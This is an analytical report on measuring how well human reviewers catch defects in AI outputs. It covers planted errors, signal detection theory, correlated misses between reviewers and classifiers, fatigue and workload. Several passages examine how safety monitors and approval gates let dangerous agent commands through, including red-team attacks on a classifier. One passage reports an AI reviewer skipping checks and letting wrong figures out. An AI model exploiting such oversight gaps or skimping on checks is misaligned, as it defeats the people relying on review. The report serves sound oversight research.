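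A regulator could use that figure to judge how well the whole system works, but would learn little from it about the human reviewers. Anthropic's staff read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag each week, so very few planted flaws would reach them. To measure its reviewers' skill, a company also has to plant flaws directly in their queue.

### Objections to planting errors

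Planting errors means deceiving staff, at least about particular items. The company can limit the deception by telling reviewers in advance that it plants errors, roughly how many, and what it will do with the results. It only has to keep secret which items are planted. Airport screeners, for example, know about threat image projection and work with it every day.

Surveillance remains a worry even when the company is open about testing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which recommends planted errors, warns that employers could use monitoring data for other purposes, such as performance evaluation. It also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people try to improve it. A written agreement, before testing starts, on how the company may use the scores would help with the first problem, and keeping the answer key secret helps with the second.

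Pistillo and colleagues point out that tests with planted errors probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. This is a strong objection to tests run only occasionally, such as during one announced week a year. The objection is weaker when the company plants errors all year and reviewers can't tell them from real defects, because any extra care then applies to real defects too.

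Reviewers might still look for signs of planting and neglect everything else. The airport evidence is fairly reassuring, because screeners caught 88% of projected threats and would have caught only about one in six if they had relied on odd angles to spot them. But Buser and colleagues warn that when the system immediately shows that a bag contained no projected threat, the screener may assume that it contains no threat at all. Software can remove planted AI outputs without telling the reviewer, so the office can give results weekly instead. Seeing the errors they missed should help reviewers learn, though the office then has to retire those items.

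The hardest objection to answer is that planted defects are unrealistic. Litvak acknowledges not knowing how the 100 planted errors compare with the errors in real papers. Planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Anthropic says Apollo's attacks on the classifier were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so it warns against treating the 7% that still got through as the miss rate in ordinary use. Basing planted errors on real failures makes them more realistic, but a company can find out how realistic they are only by comparing them with defects it did not plant.

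### Back-checks and defects found later

The company can find real defects that reviewers approved either by back-checking a random sample of approvals or by waiting for defects to cause trouble and tracing them back to the review.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness | Work for the example team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors | Share of known defects that reviewers catch | The errors may be easier or harder than real ones | 240 extra items a week, plus preparation |
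| Back-checks | Real defects among approved items | The second reviewer may miss the same defects | 300 approvals a week contain about two missed defects |
| Defects found later | Missed defects that someone eventually noticed | Many never come to light, and others take months | Little extra reviewing, but detailed records |

Back-checks are the fairest test, because the defects are real and occur in their natural proportions. They can also uncover kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant. But missed defects make up only 0.64% of the example team's approvals. A full-time back-checker working at the ordinary pace would come across about two a week and miss some of those. The team would have to review all 12,000 items again to encounter as many real defects as the office plants each week. The back-checker should be an expert with more time per item, to avoid sharing the first reviewer's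 blind spots.

Tracing defects found later depends on good records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording whether a person reviewed each AI-generated output, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped with the review. When a defect turns up, the company adds its severity and how long it took to find. It can then compare kinds of review by the defects they let through.

The comparison is weighted towards defects that are easy to notice. Someone will notice a deleted database within hours, while a user who believes a false answer may never report it. A bad rating in training data can affect a model without causing a traceable incident. The count of missed defects also rises when people look harder for them, even if the reviewers are no worse than before.

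Anthropic's announcement includes such a comparison for real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Unlike the testers, these users were doing their own work. But the two groups may have had different tasks, and an AI model graded the harm. The result makes the study's conclusion more plausible but does not confirm either of its detection rates.

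The example team could use planted errors to track its detection rate from week to week, and back-check 300 approvals a week to see whether the planted errors resemble real ones. The back-checks would find somewhat fewer than 100 missed defects a year, which is too few to track weekly changes but a good supply of new errors to plant. Because reviewers have already missed these defects, they will be harder than average to catch, so the office should mix them with defects that reviewers caught.

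## Calculating detection rates

After a week of testing reviewers with planted errors and items known to be sound, a company can count how many errors each reviewer caught and how many sound items each wrongly flagged. These counts are easy to misread because a reviewer can catch more errors by rejecting more of everything, and a score based on a few dozen items may be mostly luck.

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure when defects are rare. If 2% of outputs are defective, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time. The example team catches most defects but is right only 94.5% of the time, because of its false alarms.

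### Separating skill from strictness

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the theory to Gustav Fechner's 1860 idea that sensations are noisy measurements. For example, a 20-gram weight usually feels heavier than an 18-gram one but sometimes feels lighter.

A reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each item looks. Defective items look worse on average, but some sound items look suspicious and some defective ones look fine. The reviewer rejects every item that looks worse than a personal threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more defects and causes more false alarms, but doesn't make the reviewer any better at telling defective items from sound ones.

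The simplest version of the theory assumes that impressions of sound and defective items follow two bell curves of equal width. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(d) − z(f)

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The Excel function for z(p) is NORM.S.INV. A reviewer who flags sound and defective items equally often has a d′ of zero.

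The position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves, is

c = −[z(d) + z(f)] / 2

A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approval and wants strong evidence before rejecting anything, while a negative c means the reviewer leans towards rejection.

Reviewer A performs at the example team's usual rates, so A's d′ is 0.524 + 1.645 = 2.17. Reviewer B catches more defects than A but also raises more false alarms.

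| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate, d | 70% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate, f | 5% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.17 | 1.88 |
| Leaning towards approval, c | 0.56 | −0.10 |
| Items rejected out of 300 | 19 | 64 |
| Share of rejections that are real defects, at 2% prevalence | 22% | 8% |

B catches more defects than A but is worse at telling defective items from sound ones. If B were as lenient as A, the theory predicts that B would catch 65% of defects and wrongly flag 7% of sound items, which is worse than A on both counts. If A were as strict as B, A would catch 88% of defects and wrongly flag 16% of sound items, which is better than B on both counts.

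The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Under the theory, a threshold minimises the total cost when a missed defect costs this many times as much as a false alarm:

[(1 − p) / p] × e^(−d′c)

where p is prevalence. At 2% prevalence, A's threshold is right if a miss costs about 15 times as much as a false alarm, and B's is right if it costs about 59 times as much. A manager who believes in the higher figure should ask A to reject more readily before looking for more reviewers like B.

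Calculating d′ or c requires a false-alarm rate as well as a detection rate. Anthropic did not publish its testers' false-alarm rate, so both figures are unknown for them. If the testers rejected safe prompts as rarely as ordinary users do, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, which would mean they were poor at telling dangerous prompts from safe ones and strongly inclined to approve.

### Applying the theory to human oversight

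Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study the people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, meaning inaccurate or unfair outputs. Features of the task, the AI system and the person may change sensitivity, response bias (how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence), or both.

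Signal detection theory is easy to apply to inaccuracy, because an output is either accurate or not. Langer and colleagues point out that applying it to unfairness requires someone to choose a standard first. Two people with different standards could score the same rejection differently, one as a catch and the other as a false alarm. A company that hasn't chosen a standard can still calculate d′, but the result will measure how closely reviewers agree with whoever wrote the answer key.

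Low d′ and high c have different remedies. According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers can monitor successfully only if they have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. A reviewer who cannot open the source behind a claim will have a low d′ however hard they try, and telling them to be stricter will mostly produce false alarms. A reviewer who recognises faults but expects trouble for rejecting outputs has a high c, and more training would not help.

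*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why accuracy can miss such a change. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present, with c between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than among people working without AI. Those who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but the same c. Word puzzles are very different from reviewing, and each person made only 20 judgements, so AI suggestions may not shift a company's own reviewers in the same direction.

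Accuracy can also fall without a loss of skill. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks supposedly behind them. As these accounts grew more detailed, the models still caught at least 99% of the errors, but their accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Bias (c) moved from −0.94 to about −1.6, while sensitivity (d′) stayed between 2.2 and 2.7. These d′ values are less reliable than they look, because the formula gives infinity for a reviewer who catches every error. Researchers therefore have to adjust the detection rate to below 100%, and the result depends partly on the size of the adjustment.

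Chen and colleagues also calculated that, with equal numbers of sound and flawed items, the extra strictness was worthwhile only if a missed error did about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. At the example team's 2% prevalence, the same shift would need a ratio of more than 700.

### When d′ may mislead

A's lead over B depends on the assumption of two equal bell curves. The simpler difference d − f is 0.65 for both reviewers, so training on either reviewer's verdicts would give a model the same reward for sound work. Wixted objects to treating d − f as neutral because it also depends on a theory, usually that people either recognise something or don't, with nothing in between.

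Airport data give some reason for doubt about the bell curves. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, asked 62 people to judge X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb, and to rate the difficulty of each decision. From these ratings they worked out how detection and false alarms would change together as the threshold moved. Two straight lines fitted the results better than the curve that the theory predicts. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend reporting a second measure beside d′:

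A′ = 0.5 + (d − f)(1 + d − f) / [4d(1 − f)]

This gives 0.90 for reviewer A and 0.89 for reviewer B, which is almost a tie. B is clearly stricter, but it is much less clear that B is worse at telling sound work from defective work.

A company can test the assumption by asking reviewers how confident they are, say on a six-point scale from "definitely sound" to "definitely defective", which adds a few seconds per item. Each point on the scale is then a possible threshold, with its own detection and false-alarm rates. Plotting each threshold's two rates against each other gives a curve, and the area under it measures how well reviewers distinguish defective items from sound ones, without assuming that the curve has a particular shape.

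Reviewers who must choose the better of two answers have no threshold to set, and Wixted considers the plain percentage of correct choices a fine measure for them. If comparing two answers is no harder than judging one, the theory predicts that A would prefer a sound answer to a defective one about 94% of the time, and B about 91%.

### How many planted errors are enough

Even a perfectly steady reviewer will catch more planted errors in some weeks than in others. For n planted errors, the usual 95% margin around a detection rate is

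±1.96 × √[d(1 − d) / n]

At a true rate of 70%, this gives:

| Planted errors | How long they take at six per reviewer per week | Margin in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | One reviewer, one week | ±37 |
| 60 | One reviewer, ten weeks | ±12 |
| 240 | The whole team, one week | ±6 |
| 960 | The whole team, four weeks | ±3 |

The formula fails when the measured detection rate is close to 0% or 100%. A reviewer with a true rate of 70% will catch all six errors about one week in eight, and the formula would then give a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives a range of 61% to 100% for the same result.

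To test whether B really catches more defects than A, the central office would need about 120 planted errors per reviewer, or 20 weeks at six a week. That would give it an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if A's true detection rate is 70% and B's is 85%. To test whether A really has the higher d′, it would need about 980 planted errors and 980 known sound items per reviewer, which would take more than three years.

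Differences in strictness show up much sooner because every randomly assigned item counts towards them. The gap between A's 19 rejections a week and B's 64 is far too large to be luck, so the office can talk to B about false alarms after a week or two. But it won't know for months whether B catches more defects.

### Pooling information across reviewers

With 240 planted errors a week, the company can judge the team weekly but should judge individuals rarely. Ranking individuals is especially misleading, because a manager could reward or warn reviewers for differences due to chance. If all 40 reviewers had a true detection rate of 70%, after ten weeks the lowest score would typically be about 57% and the highest about 83%.

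The office can estimate each reviewer's detection rate more accurately by also using the other reviewers' scores. Suppose the 40 scores after ten weeks have a standard deviation of 10 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Variances add, so the true differences between reviewers have a standard deviation of about √(10² − 5.9²), or 8.1 points, and account for roughly 65% of the variance in the scores. The best estimate for each reviewer is therefore the team's average plus 65% of the difference between their score and that average. Someone who caught 33 of 60 errors scored 55%, but their estimated detection rate is about 60%.

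With less data, the estimate stays closer to the average. A reviewer who catches three of six errors in one week gets an estimate of 67%. The 65% in this example is a measure of reliability, and the airport researchers wanted that measure to reach 80% before a score affected anyone's job. Reaching 80% here would take about 130 planted errors, or 22 weeks.

Pooling can be unfair to an excellent reviewer in a mediocre team, because their estimate will lag behind their ability. It can also briefly hide a very poor reviewer. Among 40 reviewers with true detection rates of 70%, one will miss all six errors in a week about once every eight months. Hardly anyone with that rate would miss 12 in a row, so two such weeks in a row are a good reason to find out what has gone wrong.

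### When two reviewers miss the same defects

A company might have two people judge each item and let either of them reject it. A defect then gets through only if both miss it. If each misses 30% and their misses are independent, 9% of defects get through. Their misses will usually overlap more than that, because some defects are hard for everyone. For miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses,

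P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

If both reviewers have a miss rate of 30% and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the chance that both miss a defect is 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21, or 17.4%. Of the example team's 240 defects a week, one reviewer misses 72, two independent reviewers would both miss 22, and two reviewers with this correlation would both miss 42.

Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) models AI auditors that sometimes all fail together because they share components, such as the same underlying model. Under this model, two reviewers with the figures above would miss 17.4% of defects, three would miss 15.1%, and no number of reviewers could get the share below 14.6%. Human reviewers who share a rubric with a gap might reach a similar floor. If defects instead range smoothly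 from easy to hard, a third reviewer would reduce the share missed to about 12%, and each further reviewer would still help a little.

Correlation also reduces what a company learns from planted errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If reviewers' verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.4, five reviewers provide only as much information as 1.9 independent ones. When the central office gives 48 planted errors to five reviewers each in the same week, the 240 verdicts are therefore equivalent to 92 independent ones, and the margin of error on the team's weekly detection rate grows from ±6 to ±9 points. Spreading the five reviews of each error over different weeks avoids this.

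The figure of 0.4 is an assumption, but measured correlations suggest it is reasonable. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the correlations between AI systems looking for errors in astrophysics papers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with AI models on 999 images that might be fake legal evidence. Correctness correlated at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and at 0.66 to 0.84 between models. This suggests that a person and an AI system make a better pair than two AI systems. None of these figures is for two people reviewing AI outputs, and people with the same training may catch and miss the same errors more often than a person and an AI system do.

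Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even when their false alarms are nearly independent. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), two detectors of AI-written text tended to miss the same pages, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.18 on two test sets. But on 1.77 million pages written by people, both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. If two human reviewers behaved like this, the second would catch fewer extra defects than the company hoped, but almost all of the second reviewer's false alarms would be new, raising the combined false alarm rate from 5% to almost 10%.

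Working separately does not guarantee independence. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 independently developed versions of a program. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Contact between reviewers reduces independence further. The paper also cites an analysis of 58 medical cases in which an AI model repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

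One proposal is for hospitals to measure how often doctors and an AI system get the same cases wrong before they adopt the system. Doctors record a diagnosis, the AI system judges the same case separately, and experts count how often each is wrong alone and how often both are wrong. In an invented example, both are wrong in 15 of 1,000 cases (1.5%), about twice the 0.71% expected if their mistakes were independent.

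Proving that two reviewers are close to independent takes far more data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a pairing if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the expected rate. Yet they calculate that a truly independent pair would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. In most cases in such an audit, nobody makes an error. Planted errors are more efficient because each one is something reviewers could miss. When five people judge each of 48 planted errors, the office gets 480 pairs of verdicts without extra reviewing. However, pairs that share an error or a reviewer are not fully separate evidence.

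### Estimating the defects that nobody caught

Two reviewers who judge the same batch separately can also give an estimate of how many defects both missed, without any planted errors. Suppose one finds 50 defects, the other finds 40, and 25 appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught 25 of the first one's 50, which is half. If the second reviewer caught half of all defects, the 40 they found must be half of the total:

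N = 50 × 40 / 25 = 80

Suppose two reviewers independently check the same outputs. One finds 50 defects, the other finds 40, and 25 of these are the same. The estimated total is 50 × 40 / 25 = 80 defects. Together they found 50 + 40 − 25 = 65 different defects, so about 15 remain unseen. Someone has to confirm first that every flagged item is defective, because false alarms seldom overlap and would inflate the estimated total.

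According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count migrating fish, and Lincoln devised it again in 1930 to count waterfowl. Researchers have since used it to estimate how many papers a literature search missed. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) considers its use with two inspectors.

The estimate is rough when the counts are small, and infinite when there is no overlap. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) works through Chapman's corrected version, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. For the example above, it gives 79.4, with a 95% margin of ±12.8, so the number of unseen defects could be anywhere from about 2 to 27.

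Shared blind spots cause a more serious error, which a larger sample will not correct. Suppose the batch also contained 20 defects of a kind that neither reviewer can recognise. The three counts and the estimate of 80 would stay the same, but the true total would be 100, with 35 unseen.

Differences in difficulty have a similar effect even when no defect is invisible. Suppose a batch has 50 easy defects, which each reviewer catches 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each catches 20% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 50 defects, both find the same 34, and the estimated total is 74 instead of 100. The defects that the first reviewer found are mostly easy, so the share of them that the second reviewer also finds overstates the second reviewer's overall detection rate.

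Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that the overlap estimate is a minimum for the number of unseen items, provided that one reviewer finding an item doesn't make the other less likely to find it. This condition can fail when reviewers specialise. If one checks sums and the other checks sources, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate may be far too high.

Overlap between reviewers cannot reveal what all of them missed. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, some by people and some by AI, about which papers belonged in a literature review. Of the 316 papers that did belong, seven were selected in only one set, each time by people. The 316 could not include a paper that nobody had put forward, so the study could not count the relevant papers that everyone missed.

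Chang and Zhang's solution is to check a random sample of the items that nobody flagged, which for the example team means back-checking approvals. To estimate its 72 missed defects a week to within about 22 either way, the team would need to back-check about 6,100 approvals, which takes 20 weeks at 300 a week. Even that assumes the back-checkers miss nothing. The overlap estimate takes much less work and is a useful warning when it is high, but a low estimate is not evidence that few defects remain.

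### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic's study of permission prompts allows a test of the overlap estimate, because the company knew how many dangerous commands it had shown. It published enough figures to fill in the whole table by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

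If nobody had known the total, the overlap method would have estimated it at 937 × 143 / 137, or 978 dangerous commands. The testers and the classifier had stopped 943 between them, leaving an estimated 35 that got past both. The actual number was 110, more than three times as many.

The estimate was too low because the two checks were not independent. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 (about 5%) that it allowed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies.

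Some commands probably looked harmless to both people and the classifier. The overlap in judgement may be stronger than the table suggests, because some testers approved commands without reading them, which would obscure any pattern. The correlation between the misses is only 0.09, but the detection rates are so far apart that it could not have exceeded 0.14. A company that looked only at the correlation might wrongly conclude that the two checks were nearly independent.

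The overlap made little practical difference for these testers, whose main problem was a low overall detection rate. Adding them behind the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Fully independent testers with the same detection rate would have raised it to 90.5%.

With better reviewers, the overlap would matter much more. A reviewer who caught 70% of all dangerous commands, independently of the classifier, would raise the combined rate to 96.7%. If that reviewer's detection rate fell as steeply as the testers' did on commands the classifier had allowed, it would drop to about 27%, and the combined rate would be only 91.9%. A company that has people review what an automated check allows should therefore measure their detection rate on defects the check has missed.

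## Setting workload and session length

Even honest, skilled reviewers tend to miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, and they may also miss more towards the end of a long session. The company has some control over both, because it decides which items people review, how many they review, and how long they work without a break.

### Why people miss rare defects

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the images did, they missed 30% and decided much faster that an image contained no tool. In a later experiment with realistic X-rays of baggage, people missed 20% of targets at 50% prevalence and 46% at 2%, the example team's prevalence.

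Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes a study in which radiologists read 100 breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer. The researchers also slipped the 100 cases into ordinary hospital work over many months, where only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. There the radiologists missed about 30% of the planted cancers, more than double their miss rate in the test, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too.

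More misses and fewer false alarms together suggest that people mainly become more reluctant to flag anything, which in signal detection theory is a rise in the criterion, c. Reviewing text differs from searching an image, and a reviewer who has to open a source and compare two totals may be less affected than one who skims for anything odd. But people can still miss rare problems when comparing things. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake identity cards.

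Some defects are far rarer than 2%. Suppose one item in 5,000 contains a command that would delete a live database. The example team would receive two or three of these a week, and each reviewer about three a year. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches and found that people are especially likely to miss extremely rare items.

Better AI models can therefore lower reviewers' detection rates by making defects rarer. If a new model halved the example team's defect prevalence to 1% and the detection rate stayed the same, reviewers would miss 36 defects a week instead of 72. If the detection rate also fell to 60%, they would miss 48.

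Researchers have found few remedies. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of frequent targets and telling them after each image whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms.

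Feedback during ordinary work may do the opposite, since it confirms that almost everything is sound. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, feedback shifted people's thresholds when genuine and fake cards were unequally common, and did not remove the effect. The example team could instead start each week with 20 answer-key items, half of them defective, and show the right answer after each one. This would take about 7% of the week's reviewing time. The benefit might not last until Friday, so the team should first try this exercise with half of the reviewers.

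Planted errors alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because even with them, fewer than 4% of the outputs under review are defective. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding known cases improved detection no more than having two people read each image.

### How long attention lasts

European Union rules let airport screeners examine X-ray images for up to 20 minutes at a time, after which they must take a 10-minute break or do another job at the checkpoint. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) cites an airport security expert who traced the limit to laboratory research on vigilance. American screeners have a 30-minute limit, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, could not establish where it came from.

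In the classic vigilance experiment, from 1948, British radar operators watched a clock hand for occasional jumps. They began to miss more jumps after 10 to 15 minutes, and short breaks restored their performance. But anyone who looked away for a moment could miss a jump, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener decides. Speed and colleagues found mixed results for inspection work. People searching for weeds from the air got worse over several hours, while aircraft inspectors working at their own pace for four hours did not.

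Buser tested the European limit directly. In the laboratory, 71 professional screeners examined images for an hour, some with a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes and some without. Their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not decline, and the breaks did not affect it. But the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

In a later four-month trial at an international airport, 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes and stop sooner if they felt tired. Their sessions averaged 35 minutes. Across 1,170 sessions, their detection of projected threats fell with time only when they were examining many images per minute. (One coefficient in the thesis implies the opposite, but the text and conclusions describe a fall, so it is probably a misprint.) In an earlier study at another airport, detection similarly fell by two percentage points during sessions of up to 30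 minutes when screeners handled more than 5.4 images per minute.

Screeners were free to stop early and tired ones left, so the results for long sessions are probably better than they would be if the sessions were compulsory. On average, the screeners said that continuing became difficult after 39 minutes and that the best session length was 32 minutes. Buser suggests that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

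Reviewers of AI outputs resemble airport screeners more than radar operators, because each item stays available until they review it. Unlike screeners, they spend minutes rather than seconds on each item, and nobody knows whether that tires them sooner. Detection fell over long sessions in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, which is some reason for caution. The airport results suggest that pace matters at least as much as session length, so a company that shortens sessions but keeps the same daily quota may gain nothing.

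### Deciding what deserves review

The simplest way to reduce the load is to stop reviewing items that are not worth the time. A check pays when

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the item is defective, d the chance that the reviewer catches the defect, L the cost of letting it through and C the cost of checking.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of financial briefs that each contain nine figures. Checking all nine takes 27 minutes, and a wrong figure that reaches the client takes 600 minutes to correct. If a full check catches every error, it saves time overall when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contain one. If it catches only 70%, the threshold rises to 6.4%.

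Suppose the example team spends five minutes on each item. At 2% prevalence and a 70% detection rate, reviewing saves time overall if a missed defect would take more than about six hours to deal with later. If each false alarm takes someone 20 minutes to sort out, that threshold rises to about seven hours. An automated check that removed 90% of the defects first would raise the original six-hour threshold to roughly 60 hours, even if reviewers still caught 70% of the remaining defects.

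Lijo also models how long a check should last. If a reviewer's chance of finding a defect in V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one, the best checking time is

V = κ × ln[p(L − R) / κ]

where R is the cost of repairing a defect that the reviewer finds. When the formula gives a negative number, the item is not worth checking. For the example team, a 70% detection rate in five minutes implies a κ of about 4.2 minutes. With a repair cost of 10 minutes, the formula gives:

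| Cost of a missed defect | Best checking time | Share of defects caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | None | 0% |
| 5 hours | 1.4 minutes | 28% |
| 10 hours | 4.3 minutes | 65% |
| 40 hours | 10 minutes | 91% |
| 100 hours | 14 minutes | 97% |

A flat five minutes per item is therefore too long to look for a wrong date format and too short to look for a command that could destroy customer data. The formula holds only if anyone who looks long enough will find the defect, but a reviewer who lacks the skill or cannot open the source may never find it.

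These calculations depend on knowing the error rate. Lijo tested the effect of giving a reviewer the wrong rate, but the reviewer was an AI model, so the results are not direct evidence about people. When 30% of the drafts were wrong and Lijo told the model so, it checked every draft and let no errors through. When Lijo told it that only 3% were wrong, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling the model to treat the 3% as unverified did not help.

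To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a threshold, a company needs to check a random sample of items and find no defects. The sample size is roughly 3 divided by the threshold, so Lijo's 4.5% requires about 67 items, or about 95 if the checkers catch only 70% of defects. The company should also keep reviewing a random sample of any kind of item it has decided to skip, because the next model may make different mistakes.

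### When more review lowers safety

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires as items accumulate. The reviewer catches every dangerous action during the first C reviews. After that, each review lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%:

r(n) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)]

Here n is the number of reviews so far. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed to be approved by a person or blocked. Software scored each action's risk, allowed actions that scored below a cut-off and sent the rest to the simulated reviewer.

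| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people, and the curve includes no recovery after a break. The results therefore show what would happen if reviewers tired this way, and the percentages do not predict how a real team would perform.

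Under Turan's assumptions, extra review lowers safety only when routine items use up a reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive. If C is 25 and a reviewer gets 60 items a day, the average chance of catching a defect is 79%. If the company mixes in 30 harmless items, the average falls to 60%, and the reviewer catches about a quarter fewer defects. But if the harmless items come last, the reviewer catches as many defects as before. A company that can rank items by risk should therefore put the riskiest first. This is often impossible at an approval gate, because an agent's next action can't be held until the end of the day.

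*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had asked for twice as many code changes per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026, ten months later, monthly changes per active developer had risen from 21 to 44. The number of changes each reviewer handled also doubled, but the share of changes later reverted (undone) did not rise.

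However, the firm did not have people review twice as much in the same way:

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if reviewers had a fixed capacity for careful review, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

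A flat revert rate is good evidence that quality did not collapse, because someone usually notices a fault that breaks the product. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the revert rate does not count faults that nobody notices, faults repaired without undoing the change, or code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than code changes overall, and He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

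Reverts are also too rare to reveal a moderate loss of scrutiny. If the example team's detection rate fell from 70% to 50%, it would approve 120 defects a week instead of 72. If one missed defect in ten led to a revert, reverts would rise from about seven a week to 12, among more than 11,000 approvals. A manager could easily overlook that increase. With 240 planted errors a week, the manager would see the 20-point fall in detection almost at once.

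### What reviewers see

A better display might let people check more without tiring. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. The original display listed every step the agent took, and participants found it long and repetitive. When they asked the agent to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when the cart contained two.

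The researchers then compared three summaries of the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of what the task required. The final design showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy hardly changed, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in confidence means a company can't judge a display by asking reviewers whether they like it.

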